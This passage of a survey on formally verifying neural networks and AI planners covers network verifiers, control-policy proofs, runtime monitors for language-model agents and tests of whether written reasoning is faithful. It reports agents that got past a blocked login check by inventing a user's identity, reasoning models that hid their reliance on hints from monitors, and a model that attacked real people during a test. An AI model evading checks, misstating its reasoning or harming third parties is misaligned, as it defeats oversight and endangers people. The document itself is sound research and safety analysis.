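If at least one of a condition's three parts is true, they add up to 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0, and the result is 1. If all three are false, the result is 0. The network adds up these results, so with 20 conditions its output can reach 20 only if some choice of inputs satisfies every condition. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The full proof adds a few units to keep each input close to 0 or 1.

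Like the earlier result on planning problems, this result concerns the worst case. Networks trained for practical tasks may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

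Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output and then repairs them, and it splits a unit into cases only after five attempts at repair. The main results were:

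| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
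| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| With a large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples reflected the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. People decided on reflection that this behaviour was acceptable and that the specification was at fault.

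Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, so none of them guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice keeps aircraft apart. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

### The verification competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Developers compare them every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the regular track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026,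 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, as in the example above, and runs them on a graphics processor. It solved all 186 problems about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds each, and many took about two seconds. These include the properties on which Reluplex had timed out. Two other tools also solved all 186. Some of this speed comes from better hardware, but most benchmarks are much harder than ACAS Xu:

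| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings come close to respecting the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |
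| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | The same | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | The same | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

VGGNet-16, the largest network, was among the easier ones to verify. It has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Difficulty depends less on size than on how many units could be either active or inactive within the chosen input region. If the region is tiny, most units are fixed, and the verifier has few left to split into active and inactive cases. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

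The 94% figure is weak evidence about networks in general. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers, and without it the share falls to 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also choose networks that verifiers might be able to verify. For example, the vision transformers have unusually few layers, and the object-detection network is a cut-down version of a real one.

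Verifiers also make mistakes. Competition organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or somebody knew the answer in advance. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the benchmark excludes most problems with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

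The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. As more people build verifiers this way, checking the results without trusting the program that produced them will become more important. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

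### From one decision to many

These problems all concern a single run of a network, but a planner runs repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. To verify the whole system, engineers also need a model of how the machine moves. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's output over that set, compute where the machine could be at the next step, and repeat. The result is called the reachable set. If it contains no unsafe states, no run of the model can reach one.

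Small errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose that a robot drives along a corridor with walls 2 metres to either side of the centre line, and x is its distance to the right of the line. At each step the network tells it to move left by u, where:

```
u = ReLU(0.5·x) − ReLU(−0.5·x)     (which always equals 0.5·x)
next x = x − u
```

The robot halves its distance from the centre line at every step. If it starts within 1 metre of the line, it will be within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two. A verifier that uses only intervals correctly computes that the position x lies between −1 and 1 and the correction u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then subtracts the second interval from the first, ignoring the fact that u is large only when x is large, and gets an interval of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next x. After two steps its interval extends to 2.25 metres, so it can't rule out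 that the robot has hit the wall.

Better tools preserve this link between the state and the network's output, and split the starting set into smaller pieces when they still lose too much precision. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 systems. Three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, produced these results:

| System | Hidden layers | What the tool must prove | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
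|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Controller with five layers of 20 units | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot with ordinary training | 2 of 64 units | It avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 seconds | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Robot with robust training | 2 of 64 units | The same | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 units | It rises to a set height and stays there, within 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not verified |
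| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | It obeys a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Not verified | No result | Not verified |

The quadrotor is one of the largest systems in the comparison, with 12 variables for its position, speed and orientation. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting positions and speeds into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each starting range was a hundred times narrower. All the controllers in the comparison are far smaller than VGGNet-16, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

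The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of the same size, but CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other. The developers had trained the network that was faster to verify on sets of possible states instead of single states. Engineers who want a proof may therefore do better to plan for it during training than to wait for faster verifiers.

The proofs also cover less than their names suggest. The cruise control proof covers only the next five seconds, with the car ahead slowing at about 2 m/s². The earlier theorem on safe following distance had no time limit and allowed the car in front to brake four times as hard.

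Another system in the comparison involves a person. An aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below it. Every second, a network advises the pilot whether to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how sharply to follow the advice. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. Some tools could not consider every choice the pilot might make, so the organisers allowed them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle option, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA's results were:

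| Initial descent | Pilot picks the middle option | Pilot picks the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Counterexample |
| 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second | Counterexample | Counterexample |

In the second row, the same network is safe or unsafe depending on what we assume about the pilot. Even the pessimistic assumption includes only one choice per second, so it doesn't cover every sequence of choices a real pilot could make.

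### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachable sets usually cover a few seconds. To prove a property for all future time, engineers can look for a certificate, a function of the machine's state that lets them prove long-term behaviour by checking a single step.

A barrier certificate shows that a machine never becomes unsafe. For the robot in the corridor, the function could be B = |x| − 1. Three conditions are enough:

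1. B is at most 0 wherever the robot can start, because it starts within 1 metre of the centre line.
2. Wherever B is at most 0 the robot is safe, because the walls are 2 metres away.
3. If B is at most 0 now, it will still be at most 0 after the next step, because the robot halves its distance from the line.

So the robot never hits a wall, however long it drives. The condition in Strauss and Mitsch's proof about following distances plays the same role.

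A Lyapunov certificate is a function that shows a machine settles at its goal. Its value must be 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. In the corridor, |x| has these properties, and because it halves at each step, the robot gets as close to the centre line as we like.

For complicated machines nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the certificate. The training can be as unreliable as it likes, because a verifier then checks the conditions. VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind:

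- One has certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must check the conditions for every state within set limits, whereas most other benchmarks cover only small regions. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark contains certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so this even split is what we would expect if fine-tuning repaired the faulty ones.
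- The other concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, in an average limit of under 30 seconds each. PyRAT, which came third overall, found no proofs here and only eight of the counterexamples.

The quadrotor benchmark represents the aircraft's motion with a small neural network that approximates the real equations. This makes verification easier, but a proof then applies only to the approximation. Engineers would need to show separately how far the approximation can differ from the real aircraft.

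### Learned policies in planning problems

Many planners choose among discrete actions, such as which parcel to load next, and have no equations of motion. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann developed a way to verify such planners. They point out that there may be a huge number of states, and that analysing the network's decision is hard even for one set of states. Their method groups the states by a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates, and determines which groups the network's policy can move between.

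Consider a delivery robot in a corridor that ends in a staircase. It starts at position 0, and the stairs are at 100. Going forward moves it by 1 to 3 metres, and going back moves it by 1 metre. Training has produced the following policy, which is sensible except in a place where the robot never went:

| Position | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 89 | Forward |
| 90 to 97 | Back |
| 98 and 99 | Forward |

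For example, the predicates "at 80 or beyond" and "fallen down the stairs" divide the states into three groups: far from the stairs (0 to 79), near them (80 to 99) and fallen. For each pair of groups, the verifier searches for a state in the first group where the policy picks an action that could lead to the second. It finds that the robot can move from "far" to "near", and that it can fall from "near" because the policy goes forward at 98.

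Together these moves suggest that the robot can fall, but it never does in a real run. From 89 the robot can get no further than 92 before turning back. The false alarm arises because one group contains both positions the robot can reach and dangerous positions it can't. If we add the predicate "at 98 or beyond", the verifier finds no way into the dangerous group, which proves that the robot never falls. A method that ignored the policy could not prove this, because the robot is physically able to move forward from every position.

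The proof covers runs of any length and shows that the policy is safe without a shield, but only for a robot that starts at position 0. A robot that starts at position 98 will drive down the stairs.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the original method outperformed predicate abstraction without the policy and worked on more problems than listing every state. According to the review, the method requires access to the network's weights, a formal model of the task and a suitable set of predicates, which engineers had to supply by hand. Most of the optimisations also worked only for ReLUs.

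Later papers have removed some of these limits. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses false alarms like the one above to choose new predicates automatically. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann) extends the method to policies that pick the best-scoring action among those currently possible, a very common way of using a network. According to a Saarland University publication list, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the method to probabilities in 2026.

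Another option is to train a policy that is easier to check. Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, using networks in which every unit is a logical formula over the previous layer that outputs true or false. In their experiments, these networks often learned policies about as good as those of ordinary networks, and verification was much faster. Such a policy is also closer to the explicit rules that Dennis and Fisher consider verifiable with existing techniques, although a large set of formulas may still be hard for a person to read.

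### What an ethical property would need

Nearly all the properties in this section are either physical or local. A physical property concerns quantities such as height and distance, which the network receives as numbers, so engineers can describe the unsafe states with inequalities. A local property concerns inputs close to one example. Engineers can prove that tiny changes to a photo of a pedestrian don't change the label without defining what a pedestrian looks like, because they specify the property relative to that photo. The proof therefore covers only the photo and its near copies. Proving that the network recognises every pedestrian would require a formula that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images. No such formula is available, and having one would make the network largely unnecessary.

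The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to ethics is safeNLP, a set of small text classifiers. One detects when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can tell the truth. Another deals with medical questions, where bad advice could cause harm. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

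α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, but found proofs for only 418 and counterexamples for the other 662. It is hard to say what either result means for a user. A counterexample is a list of numbers inside the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof, on the other hand, doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box. It also doesn't show that the chatbot answers honestly once the classifier has recognised the question.

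For a planner, we could write an ethical property directly if the network had suitable inputs. Suppose that a care robot's network receives an input called "consent", which is 1 if the patient has agreed to share medical data and 0 otherwise:

```
for every input with consent = 0:
    score(share data) < score(keep data private)
```

This property about consent has the same form as the ACAS Xu property that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. Today's verifiers could check it on a network of similar size if one of the inputs represented consent. A network that works from camera images and recorded speech has no such input, so the property can't be stated. If a separate program supplies the value, as ETHAN's planner supplies its labels, the proof depends on whether that program determines consent correctly.

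Proving fairness requires comparing two runs of a network. To prove that a person's recorded race never changes a decision, for example, the verifier needs two copies of the network with inputs that differ only in race. Katz and colleagues used two copies to study robustness over all inputs, but succeeded only on small networks. VNN-COMP's specification format could not express such comparisons until its new version in 2026, and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems in two new benchmarks that compare ACAS Xu networks or runs. A proof that recorded race never changes a decision would still not rule out discrimination through related inputs, such as a postcode.

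A ReLU network cannot follow strict priorities exactly if it receives harm as a continuous estimate. Several of the decision modules in earlier sections use such priorities, under which any difference in danger to people outweighs every difference in property damage. Suppose two plans carry the same risk to life and plan A damages less property, so the network should prefer A. If A's risk to life then rises at all, strict priority requires plan B. But a ReLU network's scores change gradually, so a network that prefers A at the tie will still prefer it after a small enough rise. A complete verifier would therefore always find a counterexample close to a tie.

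This problem doesn't arise if the network receives only yes-or-no labels, as ETHAN does. With three plans and four labels for each, engineers could run the network on all 4,096 combinations. For continuous risks, they could weaken the property so that it applies only when the plans differ in risk to life by more than some margin. A verifier can check that version, but someone has to decide how much extra risk to life is small enough to ignore.

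## Checking planners built on language models

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and repeats. It has no input that represents a patient's consent. Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a program that looks up a booking or one that issues a refund, and letting it choose which to call.

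### Proofs about the model itself

Size is one obstacle to verifying a language model directly. A model with 70 billion parameters is nearly a million times larger than the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN often failed to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends methods related to bound propagation to BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. It aims to prove that when part of a network is found to do something on one sentence, it does the same on a limited set of similar inputs. One test used three sets of five paraphrased sentences.

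Verification also requires a formal description of the inputs and outputs, which a faster verifier would not provide. People can ask for somebody's medical records in endlessly many ways, such as through a forged letter or a request spread over several messages, and no known formula covers all of these texts. Acceptable outputs are just as hard to define. No known formula determines whether a reply is manipulative, although a program can check simpler properties, such as whether it contains a phone number.

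Researchers have therefore proved results about one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt is acceptable. A program called an "oracle" accepts or rejects complete replies. The verifier searches the tree of possible replies, always following the most probable unfinished branch.

Suppose somebody asks a clinic's chatbot for a patient's phone number, and the oracle rejects any reply that contains the number. The first word of the reply is "Sorry" with probability 0.80, "Her" with probability 0.15 and something else with probability 0.05.

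| Step | What the search finds | Probability of an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Between 0 and 1 |
| Follow "Sorry" | Refusals without the number, with total probability 0.72 | Between 0.72 and 1 |
| Follow "Her" | Replies with the number, with total probability 0.12 | Between 0.72 and 0.88 |

The remaining 0.16 belongs to replies that the verifier has not finished exploring. If the clinic requires at least 0.9, the verifier can already stop, because it has proved that this prompt is too risky.

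Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. Their verifier proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier based on random sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also covers a single fixed prompt, but it proves only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, which can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

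The method suits short replies better than plans. If a plan has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95, the whole plan has a probability of about 0.0035%, so checking it barely narrows the limits. The proof also depends on the oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation uses a stand-in, which may be anything from a keyword search to another language model. The proof doesn't cover any kind of manipulation that the stand-in fails to detect.

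### Letting the model propose and a checker decide

The main alternative is to leave the model unverified and check what it proposes. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave this arrangement a name in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In their proposal, the language model guesses plans and helps to translate them, and external critics decide whether the plans are any good. A typical version works like this:

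1. People write the rules in ordinary language, and a person or a model translates them into logic.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. A translator puts the plan into a formal language too, unless the model has written it in one already.
4. A sound checker accepts the plan, or rejects it and reports which rule it breaks.
5. After a rejection, the model revises the plan and tries again, up to some limit.

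The checker accepts only plans that follow the formal rules, however unreliable the language model is. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the argument for checking their plans still holds because nobody can prove that they plan well.

The arrangement depends on a sound checker. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that sound checkers are infeasible for tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, which makes it easy to assume that a language model is as good a critic as any. Judging whether a message to a bereaved family is kind seems to be such a task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a language model criticised plans for physical tasks. At best, it raised no false alarms and found 90% of the errors. A checker that misses a tenth of the errors may be useful,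 but it isn't sound.

### Checking a plan to cancel a flight

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, built a detailed version of this arrangement for agents that use tools. In one of their examples, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. The model proposes:

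```
look up the reservation
compute the hours since booking
if hours <= 24: cancel the reservation
otherwise: refuse
```

Soteria's model writes its plans in a small formal language, so they need no translation. The rule about flights becomes a formula requiring every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and found no flights flown. The checker follows each path through the plan, recording which calls have happened and what must be true at each point. No call checks for flown flights on the path that ends in a cancellation, so the checker rejects the plan before the agent acts on any booking.

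The checker also makes sure that a plan can't get stuck. If the plan had one branch for "less than 24 hours" and another for "more than 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither. With up to eight retries, the checker passed 65 of 68 plans built from reusable pieces it had already verified, compared with 38 of 60 plans that the model wrote in one piece.

Another run of the language model carries out the verified plan and may depart from it. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any that would break one. After a block, the agent can use the verified plan to find a permitted way forward.

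One rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. As with ALMI's duty to call for help, vetoing individual actions can't ensure this. Soteria checks before execution that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks again when the task ends. Because the task has an end, Soteria can check a rule that requires something to happen "eventually" without setting a deadline.

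He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives on 207 tasks. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of their four models:

| Benchmark | Method | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Runs with no broken rule | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | No checks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 82.0% | $0.32 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 86.0% | $0.34 |
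| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% | $0.80 |
| Retail orders | No checks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 87.7% | $0.37 |
| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 88.6% | $0.38 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% | $0.64 |
| Long tasks with files and documents | No checks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 55.8% | $0.97 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 46.5% | $0.93 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 100% | $0.43 |

The evaluation that produced the 100% result used the same rules as the enforcer, as did the 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time, so it can't show that the agent followed the airline's policy as the airline understands it. For example, one formula requires the amount of a refund to derive from data in the reservation. An agent that looked up the price and refunded double would satisfy that formula.

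The improvement in completed tasks is more informative, at least for the airline and the shop. On the long tasks, Opus completed fewer with Soteria than without any checks, which is a loss unless we consider a task completed by breaking a rule worthless.

The proof alone also achieved surprisingly little. In a separate test on the airline tasks, checking the plans without the monitor reduced violations from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for another. Adding the monitor eliminated the rest. The monitor provides the guarantee against violations, while the verified plan probably helps the agent finish its task.

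### Checking one action at a time

Most earlier systems check an agent's actions without verifying a whole plan. AgentSpec, ShieldAgent and VeriGuard, all from 2025, work this way. In AgentSpec, people write rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. VeriGuard generates a policy program, proves it correct, and then uses it as a monitor.

Dantas and colleagues collected the published results. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it, so the model can produce a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

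ProbGuard tries to act earlier by learning from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, and it reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by about 65%. Its guarantees are statistical and hold only if future runs resemble past ones.

Results like these may not carry over to other tasks. In the comparison by He and colleagues, agents with AgentSpec broke no rule in 46.5% to 93% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the long tasks, Opus completed a smaller share of runs without breaking a rule when it used AgentSpec than when it had no checks.

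Blocking unsafe actions can also leave an agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one route, the agents found another, for example by inventing a user's identity to get past a login check. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study. Soteria's results suggest that a verified plan can reduce the tax, although the two studies used different benchmarks and models.

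The formal checks add little delay, but replanning is more expensive. Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which more than doubled the cost of the airline tasks. Each long task needed only one plan, and on those tasks Soteria cost less than running Opus without checks.

### The step that nobody has proved

All these systems check formulas that a person or program has translated from the rules. No proof covers this translation. If a formula differs from the rule, a sound checker will still enforce the formula.

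When translating into logic, language models handle grammar well but have handled meaning much worse. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports results for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation into temporal logic when the formula must use names the system already defines, as a monitor would need. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar checks and relevant examples to help small models.

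| Study | Model | Well-formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues, on PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, unaided | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, best version | 92.8% | 67.1% |

These models are old or small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) finds that current models translate most of its requirements perfectly or almost perfectly, but they kept failing on a few, which weren't always the ones people had rated as difficult. This may create a different problem for someone reviewing a set of ethical rules. After reading thirty correct formulas, a reviewer may well trust the next one, and has no good way to guess where the mistake will be.

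*ReasonSTL* (2026) examined 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4, some of them subtly wrong. About a third contained errors in numbers or units, and about a third confused the names of signals. In 40%, the model read "rises above" as the moment a signal crosses a threshold, when it meant any time the signal is above it. Suppose a care robot must alert a nurse when a patient's temperature rises above 39 °C. Under the mistaken reading, the robot doesn't have to alert anyone about a patient who arrives with a temperature of 40 °C, because the temperature never crosses the threshold.

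Some sentences have several legitimate readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences and asked for every reading. ChatGPT found all the readings of three sentences, but neither of the two readings of another. If a translator picks one reading of an ethical rule without flagging the ambiguity, it makes a choice that belongs to the people who wrote the rule.

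People make translation errors too. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. The paper reports that earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", and that this causes trouble when a rule has more than one exception. There are two natural ways to write such a rule:

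```
A:  open or undressed or distressed
B:  (open or undressed) and (open or distressed)
```

Working through the cases shows how far both are from the English:

| User | What the English requires | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed | Allows either | Open |
| Undressed, distressed | Open | Allows either | Allows either |
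| Dressed, distressed | Open | Allows either | Open |

Formula B obliges the robot to open the curtains when the user is calm and undressed, which the exception was supposed to prevent. Neither formula contradicts itself, so a consistency check like those for SLEEC rules could pass both. Someone who knows no logic could still find the mistake in the second row.

Researchers are now also using language models on such rules, as in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). All the error rates above come from general or technical requirements, though, so they're only a rough guide to how often a model would misstate an ethical one. Soteria gives more direct evidence of such errors. A language model drafted its rules from the companies' policies, and the team checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. Although each set had only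 24 to 41 formulas, the team had to correct some and add missing ones.

### Whether written reasoning can be checked

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Verifying that reasoning during operation is appealing because it may contain the goals and rejected options that a robot's movements don't reveal.

Suppose an agent in a hospital sends a patient's records to a clinic. It writes that the patient has consented to sharing records with clinics and the recipient is a clinic, so sharing is permitted. A translator could put this reasoning into logic, and a theorem prover could confirm that the conclusion follows. Another program could look up the consent form to confirm the patient's consent. If the translation was right, the argument would then be valid and its premises true.

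None of this shows that the consent caused the agent to send the records. The agent might send them to anyone who claims to be a doctor and then write a justification to fit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Written reasoning is sufficient if it could determine the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. A logical check is closer to a test of sufficiency and cannot establish necessity.

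Experimenters have tested what causes a model's answer by changing something and running the model again, often by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and its reasoning should say so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, so a monitor that read the reasoning would usually have found no sign of the hint's influence.

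Another method is to change the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into it to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty. This fits earlier work, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not perform well without it. In other cases, models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. These findings are not very reassuring for ethics, because many ethical decisions are easy, such as whether to share records without consent, and the written reasoning may affect the outcome least in those cases.

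Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal concepts that a model used both in its written reasoning and when it answered directly. They removed these concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect varied considerably between layers. They conclude that only causal tests can show whether the network's internal concepts drive the answer, and that similarity between those concepts and the written reasoning is not enough.

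Wadhwa and colleagues come closest to a proof on this question. Their verifier takes a given piece of reasoning and bounds the probability that the answer that follows it will satisfy the oracle. In tests on two reasoning models, how well the answers followed the reasoning varied greatly by model and task. Each bound applies to only one prompt and one piece of reasoning, so a bound computed for one patient would not cover the next.

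For the hospital agent, the most practical test may be to change the factor it cited as decisive in its reasoning, as *Position* (2026) describes. Engineers could run a copy of the agent with no access to real records, change the consent form to a refusal, and see whether the copy still tries to send the file. If it does, consent was not decisive. If it stops, that is evidence that consent mattered in this case, though the agent may also react to things it never mentions.

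### When a model's judgement and its actions disagree

A model may also take an action that it correctly judges to be harmful when asked. In an October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. The researchers replayed the situation in simulation and separately asked the model about it. The model often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

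Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap, although its size depended partly on the wording of the question. Asking these models for justifications, as Moor suggested, would have made them look better than they were.

Checking the logic of the reasoning might have caught some of these cases. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged many of its reasons clearly invalid. But a checker would need a definition of good evidence that a person is real, which is much harder to formalise than a consent form. Often there was also no bad argument to find, since the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked, depending on the model.

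An enforcer can apply many rules without information about why the model acts. If it releases a patient's records only when the consent database contains that patient's agreement, no records leave without a recorded agreement, regardless of the model's reasoning. The causes of the model's actions matter more for principles like double effect, which depend on intentions, and for predicting what an agent will do in situations that no rule covers.

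Engineers can also design the system so that its reasoning helps determine what it does. A BDI agent acts because a particular rule fired, so logging the rule records the cause. Soteria's strict mode works somewhat like this, since the agent can take only the steps that its plan allows at that point. Engineers can verify the plan in advance, but they still don't know why the language model wrote that plan rather than another permissible one.

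## Where a proof stops applying to the deployed system

A delivery robot has to take supplies to a hospital ward. A patient has fallen in the east corridor, and the west corridor is empty. The robot's engineers have proved that its decision module never chooses an option it believes harms a person when a harmless one exists:

```
always: if the module selects an option
        and believes that this option harms a person,
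        then it believes the same of every other option on offer
```

A model checker can prove this for a small module, as AJPF did for the consequence engine. Whether the robot stays away from the patient also depends on its sensors, its predictions, the code around the module, its motors and any updates since the proof.

### False beliefs

The guarantee concerns what the module believes about the two corridors. If the module picks one of them, there are four cases:

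| Belief about the east corridor (patient on the floor) | Belief about the west corridor (empty) | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The module chooses west |
| Harmless | Harmless | Nothing about which corridor it chooses |
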